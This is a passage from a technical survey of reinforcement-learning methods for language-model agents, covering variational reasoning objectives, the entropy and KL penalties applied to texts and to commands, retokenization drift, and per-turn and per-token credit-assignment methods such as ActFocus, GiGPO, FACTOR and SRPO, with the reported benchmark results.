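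The logarithm in the objective gives hard questions more relative weight. The gradient of π(a*|s) is π(a*|s) × ∇log π(a*|s), so a method that maximizes plain accuracy gives a question with a 1% success rate one-eightieth the weight of one with an 80% success rate. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* finds this bias towards easier questions in reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, including GRPO, a popular method that scores each output relative to others for the same question. Phan and colleagues attribute some of STaR's weakness to the same effect. By the end of training, STaR could produce correct reasoning for 80.2% of the GSM8K training questions, compared with 98.8% for TRICE.

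Tang, Wang and Munos (2025), in *Learning to chain-of-thought with Jensen's evidence lower bound*, use a simpler objective that needs no memory. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average, so

Σ p(z|s) × log π(a*|s, z) ≤ log π(a*|s), with the sum over all z

The left side is easy to estimate, because it is an average over reasoning that the model writes itself. Its gradient for one sampled z has two terms:

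log π(a*|s, z) × ∇log p(z|s) + ∇log π(a*|s, z)

The first is a policy gradient in which the reward for the reasoning is the log-probability of the correct answer, a*, given that reasoning. The second is ordinary supervised training on a*, with the model's own reasoning in the context. The program inserts a* after the reasoning and computes the probability of a*, so it never samples or checks an answer.

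The bound can be loose. In the earlier blackjack example, the probability of "hit" was 0.1 after text A and 0.8 after B or C, or 0.52 overall. If "hit" were the correct answer, log π(a*|s) would be −0.65, but the bound would be −1.05, because the low probability after text A pulls the average logarithm down sharply. Tang and colleagues tighten the bound by averaging the probabilities over n reasoning texts before taking the logarithm. In the example, this gives −0.83 with two texts and −0.72 with four.

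They compared the method with reinforcement learning on MATH, a set of competition problems, using Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. A program that recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions provided the reinforcement learning reward and scored the final results. With the 8B model, reinforcement learning did best on the training problems, but the four-text bound did about as well on the test problems. With the 70B model, the bound reached about 70% on the test problems, modestly more than reinforcement learning for roughly the same computation. This is a good result for a method with no answer checker, although it covers only one dataset.

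Tang and colleagues also prove that replacing the right-or-wrong reward with the probability π(a*|s, z) can't increase the variance of the policy gradient. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) trains models with this reward. The method averages over the answers that could follow one reasoning text, so the noise from sampling the reasoning remains. By contrast, g_command averages over the reasoning texts that could precede one answer. Both are examples of Rao-Blackwellization, which replaces a random quantity with its average given partial information. According to *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), language model training is only beginning to use this technique explicitly.

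When a question is hard, few of the sampled reasoning texts make the correct answer likely. *RAVR* (2025) and *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) therefore also sample reasoning from a distribution conditioned on the answer. The second paper warns that improving this distribution need not improve the distribution the model uses when it doesn't have the answer. In an earlier, extreme case, a model that Phan and colleagues trained to write reasoning from both the question and the answer learned to imitate ordinary reasoning until the end, then paste in the correct answer even when it contradicted the preceding steps.

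### Why these methods rarely suit agents

All of these methods need a correct answer, preferably one that can be written in only one way. Tang and colleagues note that a checker can accept both "pi" and "3.1415926", but their bound would have to sum the probabilities of every acceptable form. The output also needs a clear boundary between the reasoning and the answer, such as the phrase "the final answer is".

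*Native Reasoning Models* (2026) extends the approach to tasks without automatic checkers by combining the probabilities of the tokens in a reference answer. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) learns a reward from expert answers. Both methods still require someone to have written a good answer.

An agent's next command often has no such reference. Many search queries could find the same document, and the value of an email depends on the reply. In blackjack, the move from a printed strategy table could serve as a*, but this would train the model to imitate the table rather than to maximize its winnings. g_text still works when only the outcome of the executed command is known.

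### When rewards for outcomes lead to thinking

The text estimator makes any reasoning that preceded a good return more probable, but a model may learn to act without reasoning instead. Hanna and Corrado studied this choice in the model of thoughts and environment actions described earlier, which they call a "thought MDP". A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of an environment in reinforcement learning. They assume that rewards are never negative, that each thought leads from the current thought state, τ, to exactly one new state, τ′, and that the agent can reach a positive reward from every situation.

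Their analysis uses policy iteration, which computes the exact value of the current policy and then switches to the best action in every state. A thought that leads to state τ′ is worth γ × v(s, τ′), where v is the expected discounted return under the current policy and γ is the discount factor. An update can therefore replace a command with a thought only if v(s, τ′) is greater than v(s, τ), the condition given earlier.

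The thought adds one step of discounting, so the new thought state must be worth enough more than the best immediate command to offset it. With γ = 0.9 and a best immediate command worth 0.50, the thought state must be worth more than 0.50/0.9, or about 0.556.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent in a corridor of ten positions has two thought states. At first, its policy walks away from the goal in one thought state and towards it in the other. After one update, the agent switches to the better thought state and then walks to the goal. After four updates, it no longer needs the thought near the goal, and after ten it walks straight there from every position. This fits the result that an optimal policy in this model never thinks.

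A second result concerns learning from trial and error. Suppose the agent's chance of reaching the goal is at least p₀ in its initial thought state and at least p₁ in a second one, and it takes the thought that leads to the second state with probability at least p_c. Thinking then lowers an upper bound on the difficulty of the task if p_c × p₁ > p₀. For example, if p₀ is 0.01 and p₁ is 0.2, the agent has to try the useful thought more than 5% of the time. The starting model therefore has to contain the better behaviour already and sometimes produce the thought that triggers it.

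Hanna and Corrado tested this idea outside language, in a five-by-five grid. They first trained a small transformer to imitate an agent that walked to one corner after the signal "A" and to the opposite corner after "B". They then rewarded it only for visiting both corners in order. When the model could output the signals itself, it learned the new task much faster than when it could only move. It settled on about two signals per episode, one before each walk. Models without the imitation training learned nothing, whether or not they could output signals.

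The proof that an optimal policy never thinks assumes that the agent can learn any action in any state. Banerjee and colleagues' proof about restrictive formats suggests that a transformer can't always do this without reasoning first, so reasoning can remain useful even after extensive training. The proof that an optimal policy never thinks also requires discounting, because without it a thought doesn't reduce the return. The model also assumes that the environment waits while the agent thinks, which is true of blackjack but not of driving.

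### Penalties on texts and penalties on commands

Training often adds a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually the model from before training. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, the average of log(p(y|s)/p_ref(y|s)) over texts from the current model. For a fixed parser, this divergence splits into two parts:

KL(texts) = KL(commands) + Σ π(a|s) × KL(texts given a), summed over all a

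The second part penalizes changes in wording that don't change the command. Suppose two texts both lead to "hit", and training changes their probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence between commands is 0, but the divergence between texts is 0.37. Tang and colleagues plot accuracy against the divergence between texts, so two models at the same point on the plot may have changed their answers by very different amounts.

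This difference would disappear if training reached the exact optimum. *Escaping the Verifier* gives the optimal distribution over answers under a text-level penalty, which in this report's notation is

π*(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) × exp(R(a)/β)

A penalty on the commands alone gives the same optimal command probabilities as a penalty on the full text. The reward doesn't depend on the wording, so the optimal model under the full-text penalty keeps the reference model's proportions among texts with the same command. Real training stops well before the optimum, so the extra penalty on wording can still affect the result.

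Entropy bonuses differ even at the optimum. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and a bonus for it discourages a model from settling on one action too early. It splits in the same way:

H(texts) = H(commands) + Σ π(a|s) × H(texts given a), summed over all a

A choice between two commands has an entropy of at most 0.69 nats. If 200 reasoning tokens average 0.3 nats each, they contribute 60 nats. A model can therefore get almost all of the entropy bonus by varying its wording, even if it always produces the same command.

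With a text-level bonus of weight α, the optimal probability of a command a is proportional to N_a × exp(R(a)/α), where N_a is the number of texts that parse to a and R(a) is its return. The bonus therefore favours commands that the parser accepts in more forms. If three texts parse to "hit", one parses to "stand" and both moves earn the same return, the optimal policy hits 75% of the time, compared with 50% under a bonus on the commands.

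Published methods generally apply the entropy bonus to tokens. *EPO* (2025) trains agents over many turns and averages the entropy of every token within each turn. In an output with 200 reasoning tokens and a one-token command, the command supplies one of the 201 values in the average.

*Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a plain entropy bonus made the distribution of a model's first token nearly uniform and moved many meaningless tokens to the top. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) explains that such a bonus works when there are few actions but is very inefficient over a vocabulary with few useful tokens. Both papers limit the bonus to a smaller set of plausible tokens. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, concludes that entropy bonuses should apply to tokens rather than whole sequences, but that their role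 is less clear in language model training than in classical reinforcement learning.

Limiting the bonus to plausible tokens prevents nonsense but doesn't measure how varied the commands are. A program could estimate that variety by drawing several texts from each prompt and counting the parsed commands.

### When parsing changes the tokens

The text estimator requires the gradient of the log-probability of the exact tokens that the model sampled. An agent can easily get this wrong, because its program decodes the tokens into text for parsing and may later re-encode the text as different tokens. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* gives the example of a model that writes "HAVING" as the tokens "H" and "AVING", which the training program later encodes as "HAV" and "ING". The text and the reward are the same, but the gradient now applies to tokens that the model never sampled. The average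 of ∇log p over these tokens is generally not zero, so even a constant reward can change the model's behavior.

Tool calls add a second problem. The parser turns a call into a data object, which the software later converts back to text for the next prompt. This can change the spacing or the order of fields. Some parsers also silently repair broken JSON, so the training program receives a correct call where the model wrote a faulty one, and training can't correct the fault. LMSYS (2026) describes similar changes when software reapplies a chat template (the code that turns a list of messages into a single prompt) at every turn, including templates that delete earlier reasoning.

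The remedy is to keep the original tokens. vLLM can now return token IDs along with the text, and *ProRL Agent* (2026) passes them unchanged from the sampler to the training program. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) recommends never re-encoding decoded text. The program still parses each output to find the command, but it keeps the sampled tokens in a running list and adds only the tool's response. This requires a chat template that doesn't alter earlier tokens when a tool response is added. Of the 19 model families Hugging Face checked, 18 met this condition, and Qwen3 needed a one-line change.

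Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how much a training update depends on how the same text is split into tokens. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on three-digit addition and split about one token in 25 into two smaller tokens with the same characters. This moved the update 0.556 times as far as replacing the whole batch of outputs with a different one. Splitting an early token moved the update 1.65 times as far as splitting a late one. These shifts in the update pointed partly in the same direction from batch to batch, so they may not cancel out over time.

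When Dong and Qin decoded and re-encoded real outputs from four models, up to 5.2% of the outputs changed, but at most 0.08% of the tokens did, about a fiftieth of the rate in the addition experiment. They also ran 18 pairs of training runs on GSM8K, splitting a tenth of the tokens in one run of each pair. The run with the original tokens finished ahead in 14 pairs. Its average lead over all 18 pairs was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8.

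These results make it doubtful that re-encoding alone often ruins training, although vLLM's article suggests that it can. However, Dong and Qin studied only token changes that preserve the text. Parsing and rewriting changed the text in all nine tool calls they constructed as tests, and nobody has similarly measured how those changes affect training. Keeping the original tokens avoids both kinds of change.

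Dong and Qin prove that reweighting the update is not a substitute, using a simple model with strings of two characters. One version stores a probability for each whole string, and the other stores probabilities one character at a time. After the model samples "ab", an update to the first version changes the ratio between the probabilities of "ba" and "bb", unless those probabilities were equal. In the second version, the ratio depends only on the probabilities that follow "b", which the update doesn't change. Only a weight of zero makes the two versions agree. The proof covers separate tables of probabilities, not neural networks with shared parameters.

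The sampler and the training program can assign different probabilities even to identical tokens, because they run different numerical routines. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) treats this as a separate source of error. Because both programs assign a probability to the same token, the training program can correct for the difference by multiplying each token's contribution by the ratio of the two probabilities, usually with an upper limit on the ratio.

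Agents that rewrite their own history are a harder case. When the prompt gets too long, some delete old reasoning or replace many turns with a summary, so the later prompt contains text that the model never sampled in that position. Hugging Face suggests treating everything up to the last rewrite as a fixed prompt and training only on what follows. In a long episode, this may leave a few hundred usable tokens out of tens of thousands.

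## Which tokens and which turns deserve the credit

The text estimator applies one return to every token the model wrote in an episode, although a few tokens in a few turns may have decided the outcome. Credit assignment means working out which tokens and turns those were. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) divides the problem for agents into two levels, which turn mattered and which tokens mattered within that turn.

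### One return for every token

Suppose the blackjack agent hits on 12 and draws a four, hits on 16 and draws a five, then stands on 21 and wins. In its reasoning on the second turn, the agent misreads the dealer's nine as a six. The return of 1 applies to all three turns, so the update reinforces the misreading as strongly as the decision to stand on 21.

GRPO spreads credit in the same way, but it measures each return against other attempts at the same task. The training program runs a group of episodes from the same starting point and gives episode i the advantage

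A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

An advantage is a return minus a baseline, here divided by the group's standard deviation. If three of eight episodes succeed with a return of 1 and the rest get 0, each success has an advantage of about 1.29 and each failure about −0.77. Every token in an episode gets that episode's advantage. As *TAPO* (2026) notes, recent methods usually train on each turn as a separate example but still give it the advantage of its whole episode, so a wrong click in a successful episode gets the same positive advantage as a correct one.

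This doesn't bias the gradient, but it adds noise. Suppose an episode has ten turns of similar length and predictability, each with its own parameters, and only one of them affects the return. About nine-tenths of the squared length of a one-episode update then comes from the other nine. Real episodes can be much longer. In ALFWorld, an episode can last 50 turns and exceed 20,000 tokens (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025, *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*).

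PPO, another common training method, limits how far one update can move the probabilities. It also trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the return from each point in the text, so it can give each token a different advantage. In the simplest setting, a token's advantage is R − V, where V is the critic's prediction just before that token. This still credits the token with everything that happened afterwards, including lucky cards, and an inaccurate critic can add further error. In Feng and colleagues' ALFWorld tests, PPO reached 54.4% success with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 72.8% for GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO was slightly ahead, at 80.4% against 77.6%.

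### Weighting the reasoning against the command

In 2024, Zhai and colleagues worked on assigning credit within a single turn. They first trained a version of LLaVA, a vision-language model, on examples of each task, then used PPO to train it on the rewards that its parsed commands earned. The five tasks were blackjack, NumberLine (moving a number towards a target), a version of ALFWorld with pictures, and two card games in which the agent built a formula one number or operator at a time. In EZPoints, the formula uses two cards to make 12, and in Points24, it uses four cards to make 24.

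PPO compares an action's probability before and after an update, so the program needs a value for log π(a|s). The exact value requires a sum over all texts. The obvious substitute is the log-probability of the sampled text, which splits into a part for the reasoning z and a part for the command text c:

log p(y|s) = log p(z|s) + log p(c|s, z)

Almost all of the total came from the reasoning, as the averages over 1,000 samples show.

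| Task | Reasoning | Command text |
|---|---|---|
| NumberLine | −3.4 | 0.0 |
| Blackjack | −2.2 | 0.0 |
| EZPoints | −9.0 | 0.0 |
| Points24 | −37.6 | 0.0 |
| ALFWorld | −20.3 | −0.4 |

A log-probability of −37.6 corresponds to a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ for the exact wording of the reasoning. Once the model had written that reasoning, the command was almost certain. Because the parser reads only the command, Zhai and colleagues reduced the weight of the reasoning and scored an action as

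λ × log p(z|s) + log p(c|s, z)

where λ is between 0 and 1. Their main experiments used values from 0.2 to 0.5.

This score partly measures how predictable the wording of the reasoning was, which is irrelevant to how often the agent chooses the command, so no single value of λ makes it a good estimate of log π(a|s). Suppose the model picks the same card whatever reasoning it writes. Then π(a|s) = 1 and log π(a|s) = 0, but with λ = 0.3 and reasoning as unpredictable as on Points24, the score would be about −11.

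On NumberLine, training worked with λ from 0.3 to 0.5 but failed at 0.1 or below and at 0.7 or above. Zhai and colleagues explain that a large λ lets the reasoning dominate the score, while a small one reduces the benefit of reasoning during training.

Based on the log-probabilities, low values of λ may fail for a more specific reason. When a token has probability p, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to its own raw score is 1 − p, which is only 0.001 for a command token with probability 0.999. A λ near zero therefore removes the part of the text where several options were still likely and keeps a part that training can barely adjust.

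PPO's limit on each update may have contributed to the failure at high values of λ. If an update makes each of 100 reasoning tokens 0.5% more probable, the probability of the whole text rises by 65%. PPO stops reinforcing the text once the rise passes a limit, typically 20%. Setting λ to 0.3 multiplies the reasoning's log-probability by 0.3, so the same update raises the ratio that PPO limits by only 16%. Zhai and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

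Training without reasoning text greatly lowered the agent's success rate on NumberLine but did not lower it at blackjack, judging by the highest rate reached during each training run. The drops on the other tasks were in between.

| Task | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| NumberLine | 89.4% | 26.9% |
| EZPoints | 50.0% | 29.9% |
| Points24 | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Blackjack | 40.2% | 40.4% |
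| Average of these four | 45.5% | 24.3% |
| ALFWorld | 21.7% | 16.3% |

NumberLine accounts for about three-quarters of the difference between the two averages. But a small network with the same image encoder and no language model reached 87.1% on that task, so it does not require reasoning in words. The result shows only that reasoning helped this language model learn the task. The language model's advantage was clearer on EZPoints, where the small network scored 0%. All the scores are also somewhat higher than a typical result, because success rates fluctuate during training and each score is taken from the highest point of its run.

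The gains from training were also uneven. The average over the first four tasks rose from 18.4% to 45.5%, but ALFWorld improved only from 17.7% to 21.7%, and Points24 did not improve. Zhai and colleagues suggest that ALFWorld gained less because it combines several kinds of task and has many more possible actions.

### A weight can reverse the update

Choosing a λ other than 1 changes what the training program climbs towards. Let G_z be the average of R × ∇log p(z|s) and G_c the average of R × ∇log p(c|s, z). Leaving aside PPO's critic and limits, the gradient of the expected return is G_z + G_c, but the weighted score gives the average update

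λ × G_z + G_c

If the reasoning and the command depended on separate parameters, multiplying the reasoning term of the gradient by a factor λ between 0 and 1 would only slow down learning for the reasoning. In a language model they share parameters, so the reasoning and command terms can conflict. Suppose that increasing one parameter makes useful reasoning more likely, which raises the expected return at a rate of 1, but also makes the model choose worse commands after that reasoning, which lowers the return at a rate of 0.5. The true gradient is 0.5, so training should increase the parameter. With λ = 0.3, the update is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so training decreases it instead.

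When G_z and G_c do not conflict, a small enough weighted step still raises the expected return, even if it doesn't follow the steepest direction. The weighting also reduces the variance from the reasoning part, multiplying it by λ², or 0.09 at λ = 0.3. The method therefore accepts some bias in exchange for less variance, and finding out whether this is worthwhile requires experiments.

### Giving command tokens more weight

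Two years later, *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to agents that act over several turns. Its experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Before training, command tokens made up 2.6% to 15.3% of the output, depending on the task and model. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the share was 3.9% for the largest model.

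Their method, ActFocus, multiplies each token's contribution to the update by a weight w:

w = α for a reasoning token

w = 1 + β × sigmoid((E − μ)/σ) for a command token

The main experiments used α = 0.1 and β = 0.5. The energy E is −log Σ exp(raw score), summed over the vocabulary, with raw scores from a frozen copy of the original model. The program standardizes E using its mean μ and standard deviation σ over the command tokens in the batch, then applies the sigmoid function to get a number between 0 and 1. Command tokens get weights between 1 and 1.5, with larger weights for tokens that the frozen model was less sure about. The program then divides the weighted sum by the total weight. On Sokoban, the weighting raises the command tokens' share of the total weight from about 4% to about a third.

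He and colleagues based the method on a correlation between the variance of returns and the average energy of tokens, measured over several episodes of each Sokoban prompt. The correlation was 0.54 for command tokens and close to zero for reasoning tokens, so they concluded that the useful training signal lies in the commands.

The correlation suggests only that command-token energy helps to identify prompts with uncertain outcomes, but it does not show which tokens caused those outcomes. Averaging over almost 200 reasoning tokens per turn could also hide a few decisive ones. If the reasoning has already determined the command, as it nearly always had in Zhai and colleagues' agent, changing the reasoning may be the only effective way to change the action.

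The table compares success rates at the end of training with equal weights and with ActFocus. The Sudoku model has 1.5 billion parameters and the others have 3 billion.

| Task | PPO, equal weights | PPO, ActFocus | GRPO, equal weights | GRPO, ActFocus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 26.2% | 37.5% | 0.0% | 23.2% |
| FrozenLake (crossing slippery ice) | 16.6% | 27.0% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| Sudoku on a 4×4 grid | 81.2% | 95.7% | 15.8% | 79.5% |
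| WebShop (buying the requested item) | 22.7% | 36.7% | 14.1% | 51.6% |

ActFocus improved the final result in every PPO test, including those on smaller models. The largest gain was on Sudoku with the half-billion-parameter model, from 16.2% to 81.4%. With GRPO, much of the gain came from avoiding a collapse late in training. The equally weighted Sudoku run reached 70.9% before falling to 15.8%, and the best ActFocus result was 80.9%. Comparing the peaks instead of the final results reduces the gain from 63.7 points to 10. With GRPO, ActFocus did worse on FrozenLake by either measure. The tables don't show the spread across repeated training runs, which matters for methods this unstable.

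The best weight for reasoning again depended on the task. On Sokoban it was 0.1, a value at which Zhai and colleagues' method had failed on NumberLine. On WebShop it was 0.3, and training collapsed when the weight was zero. He and colleagues suggest that WebShop requires the model to keep improving its reasoning, for example about how to reword a search or compare products. With too little weight on reasoning, training also does little to counter thought collapse, in which reasoning becomes repetitive and disconnected from the situation.

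The energy term contributed about half of the improvement on WebShop with PPO. Lowering the weight on reasoning, without the energy term, raised the success rate from 22.7% to 29.7%. Adding the energy term with β = 0.5 raised it to 36.7%, but with β = 2 it fell to 25.4%. Energy is an odd measure of uncertainty, because adding the same number to every raw score changes the energy without changing any probability. He and colleagues regard this extra information about scale as useful. When they replaced energy with entropy, which depends only on the probabilities, the success rate was 30.9%.

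The paper reports no extra running time or memory. But the frozen model has to process every output, so this holds only if the training program already runs such a model, for example to measure how far the agent has drifted from its starting point.

### Comparing turns that start from the same state

ActFocus changes how much each kind of token counts, but under GRPO a good command and a bad one in the same episode still get the same advantage. Comparing different commands given in the same situation can tell them apart. Running extra episodes from every turn to get these comparisons would take a lot of compute. GiGPO, by Feng and colleagues, instead uses situations that already occur more than once in a group of episodes, such as the same web page or the same room.

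For each turn, the program computes the discounted return from that point on. With reward r_k at turn k and a discount factor γ, this is

R_t = r_t + γ × r_{t+1} + γ² × r_{t+2} + …

It then collects all the turns that began in the same state and compares their returns:

A_turn = (R_t − mean of R_t in that state) / F

F is either the standard deviation or 1. Training uses the advantage A_episode + ω × A_turn, where A_episode is the usual comparison between whole episodes and ω = 1 in the experiments.

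Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with WebShop. In one episode, the agent clicks the second item on a results page, finds it is wrong, goes back, clicks the first item and buys it. In another, it moves from the same results page to the next page and never finds the item. The results page is the shared state, and the agent leaves it in three ways. The table works through this example with γ = 0.95, F = 1 and a reward of 1 for the purchase.

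| Choice on the results page | Discounted return | A_turn | A_episode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First item (correct) | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Second item (wrong) | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Next page | 0.00 | −0.60 | −0.50 | −1.10 |

The correct click gets more credit than the wrong one, but the wrong click still gets a large positive advantage because the agent recovered from it. The difference comes only from discounting, so with γ = 1 the two would get equal credit. The method can't discourage the wrong click until training includes further episodes in which the agent makes that click and doesn't recover.

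GiGPO nevertheless improved clearly on GRPO. The table shows average success rates over three training runs, with F = 1 for GiGPO.

| Model and task | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 72.8% | 86.1% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, WebShop | 56.8% | 67.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 77.6% | 90.2% |
| 7 billion parameters, WebShop | 66.1% | 75.2% |

Removing either the episode-level or the turn-level advantage reduced performance substantially. The method added very little computing time because it only required looking up matching states and doing some arithmetic. This took 0.54 seconds per training iteration, compared with about 363 seconds for everything else. The paper reports an overhead of less than 0.002%, but these timings imply about 0.15%.

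The method depends on states repeating exactly. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of distinct states occurred at least twice in a group. Early in training, this was partly because the agent kept returning to the same states. Later, most states occurred six to eight times in groups of eight episodes, which suggests that all the episodes followed much the same route. If they also choose the same command in each state, there are few different actions to compare. On a live website, a changing advertisement or timestamp could prevent any two pages from matching. A_turn would then be zero and the method would reduce to GRPO. Feng and colleagues suggest matching similar states instead of identical ones.

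Comparing clicks made on the same page can also be misleading. Suppose two agents reach the same results page, but one has already read the first item's description and knows it is unsuitable. If the prompt contains this history, it can affect both the next click and the final result, so a comparison based only on the page mixes the effect of the click with the effect of what the agent knew. Zhang constructs an extreme case in which a hidden fact determines the action and every episode succeeds. The records are then consistent with the action helping on average or doing harm, so no amount of such data can show whether its credit should be positive or negative.

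### Dividing the credit without changing the total

FACTOR, the method in *How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026), divides an episode's advantage among its turns, then divides each turn's share among the tokens of its command. Neither step changes the total being divided.

For the first step, a small network estimates the value V of each situation, which is the return the agent can expect from there. Turn t gets the credit

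A_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

A turn thus gets credit for improving the agent's prospects. The program sets V to the baseline b at the start of the episode and to zero at the end. The credits add up to R − b, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once.

Suppose an agent succeeds in four turns, with b = 0.5 and a reward of 1 at the end. The estimated value is 0.3 after the first turn, 0.8 after the second and 0.9 after the third. The credits for the four turns are then −0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 0.5. The first turn gets negative credit even though the episode succeeded. If the network wrongly estimates 0.2 instead of 0.8 after the second turn, the credits become −0.2, −0.1, 0.7 and 0.1. They still add up to 0.5, so a correct total is no evidence that the right turn got the credit.

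To train the network, the program restores two intermediate states from each episode, including the state of the environment, and runs four short continuations from each. Ma and colleagues checked the resulting credits against separate estimates from more continuations. The two agreed on whether a turn deserved positive or negative credit 84.2% of the time, and agreement rose from 76.8% early in training to 89.2% later.

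The second step uses the environment's reply to the command. The program calculates the log-probability of each command token twice, once with the reply in the prompt and once without it. Let Δ_j be the difference for token j. If the command was "take pear from shelf" and the reply confirms that the agent has picked up a pear, "pear" becomes more probable in hindsight. For a command with L tokens, the program limits Δ_j to between −3 and 3, reverses its sign if the turn's credit is negative, and calls the result s_j. The token's share is

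ρ_j = (1 − η)/L + η × exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_k), with the sum over all tokens k in the command

and its coefficient in the update is L × ρ_j × A_t. Here η determines how unevenly the credit falls. The shares are never negative and add up to 1, so the coefficients average exactly A_t and all have the same sign.

For example, in a four-token command with A_t = 0.5, η = 0.5, and scores of 2 for one token and 0 for the others, the token that scored 2 gets a coefficient of 0.96 and the other three get 0.35 each, for an average of 0.5. The program also averages within each command before averaging across commands, because otherwise a six-token command would count twice as much as a three-token command with the same credit.

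Ma and colleagues compared FACTOR with their own reproduction of SERL, a 2026 method that also uses the environment's replies to weight tokens but does not keep the average weight within a command at 1. In SERL, that average differed from 1 by more than 10% for 28% of commands. The table shows success rates for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, averaged over three runs. ScienceWorld is a text game of simple science experiments.

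| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.4% | 64.3% | 35.5% |
| SERL | 89.8% | 80.0% | 44.7% |
| FACTOR | 92.0% | 82.4% | 48.9% |
| FACTOR without separate credit for turns | 89.9% | 80.5% | 45.4% |
| FACTOR with equal shares for command tokens | 92.2% | 80.8% | 46.8% |
| FACTOR with credits shuffled between turns | 90.8% | 82.5% | 44.9% |

The gains over SERL are 2.2, 2.4 and 4.2 points, much smaller than SERL's lead over GRPO. Most of the improvement comes from giving each turn separate credit. On WebShop, however, shuffling the credits between turns made no difference, so the gain there can't come from identifying the right turn. On ScienceWorld, shuffling lowered the score by 4 points, almost the whole gain. Dividing credit unevenly among command tokens helped on two tasks and made almost no difference on ALFWorld.

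FACTOR required 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment as SERL and 1.25 times as much time. When Ma and colleagues gave SERL extra training steps to match FACTOR's computing time, FACTOR still scored 1.6 to 3.6 points higher. A smaller version of FACTOR, with one continuation from one restored state, took 1.06 times as long as SERL and achieved a little under half of the average gain in a single-run test.

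FACTOR applies its new credits only to command tokens. The reasoning tokens, which make up most of the text, all keep the advantage of the whole episode. The misread card in the blackjack example would therefore still get the same credit as the rest of the reasoning in that game. The uneven division among command tokens also applies only from step 11 to step 49 of the 150 training steps.

### Restarting from the middle of the reasoning

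To give different credit to different parts of the reasoning, a program can return to an intermediate step and let the model continue several times. The continuations share everything before that point, so any difference in their results must come from what followed. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, use this idea on tasks with a single answer. Their main method, SRPO, works as follows:

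1. The model writes its solution as a series of separate steps, and the program samples solutions until one is wrong.
2. The same model reads the wrong solution and names the first faulty step.
3. The program keeps the steps before the fault and samples four new continuations from there.
4. Each continuation gets the advantage A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r), calculated within its group of four.
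5. The update applies this advantage only to the new tokens.

If x is the prompt plus the steps that the program kept, and continuation i has T_i tokens, the update for a group of G continuations follows

(1/G) × Σ (A_i/T_i) × Σ ∇log p(y_{i,t} | x, earlier new tokens)

where the outer sum is over continuations and the inner one over their new tokens. The program also trains on four complete solutions in the usual way. A second method, RRPO, is identical except that it restarts from a random step.

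Samanta and colleagues prove that choosing the restart point well can help considerably. Suppose that in 10% of visited states some other action would be better by at least a fixed margin, that a perfect judge can identify these states, and that there is almost nothing to gain in the others. Restarting only from the states the judge identifies then needs 100 times fewer full continuations than restarting at random, and the guaranteed improvement from each update is five times larger. The judge still has to check about ten states to find each useful one.

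Samanta and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to locate the errors in failed programs and found that only about half of the trained model's restart points were at or before the true error. At least one of four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of these cases, compared with 16.3% when the restart point came after the error, so that the retained text already contained it. All four continuations had the same result, usually failure, in 88% of groups at the start of training and 66% at the end. The advantages in these groups were zero, so the model learned nothing from them.

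Training with SRPO on 400 olympiad mathematics problems gave the best score on seven of ten reasoning benchmarks for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and on six of ten for a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model. Random restarts did about as well as GRPO overall. The gains are hard to interpret. On olympiad problems, the Qwen model scored 25.5% after SRPO, 25.0% after GRPO and 26.0% with no training. On physics questions, its score rose from 26.6% before training to 45.5% after SRPO, but the standard deviation across three runs was 11.8 points. Because the model improved in physics but not in olympiad mathematics, the gain could partly reflect better-formatted answers rather than fewer faulty steps.

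The coding results are more consistent with the theory. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, SRPO reached the same success rates as GRPO two to three times faster and finished higher, while random restarts again matched GRPO. Training and testing used the same problems, with some of each problem's automated checks held back for testing, so the result doesn't show how well the improvement transfers to new problems. SRPO used 1.08 times as many tokens as GRPO but took about 1.5 times as long to train, because it can't begin the new continuations until the model has found a fault in an earlier solution. If the speed-up refers to training steps, SRPO was closer to 1.3 to 2 times faster in elapsed time.

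Samanta and colleagues leave agents to future work. Restarting a mathematical solution requires only the earlier text, but an agent's commands also change its environment. Zhang shows that comparing continuations gives an unbiased estimate of an action's effect if each one starts from the same restored state and proceeds under the same rules. For an agent that edits files, restoring the state means undoing the later edits as well as shortening the transcript. Otherwise, a continuation might succeed only because an earlier attempt had already fixed the file.

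## Exploration, and whether the reasoning decides the command

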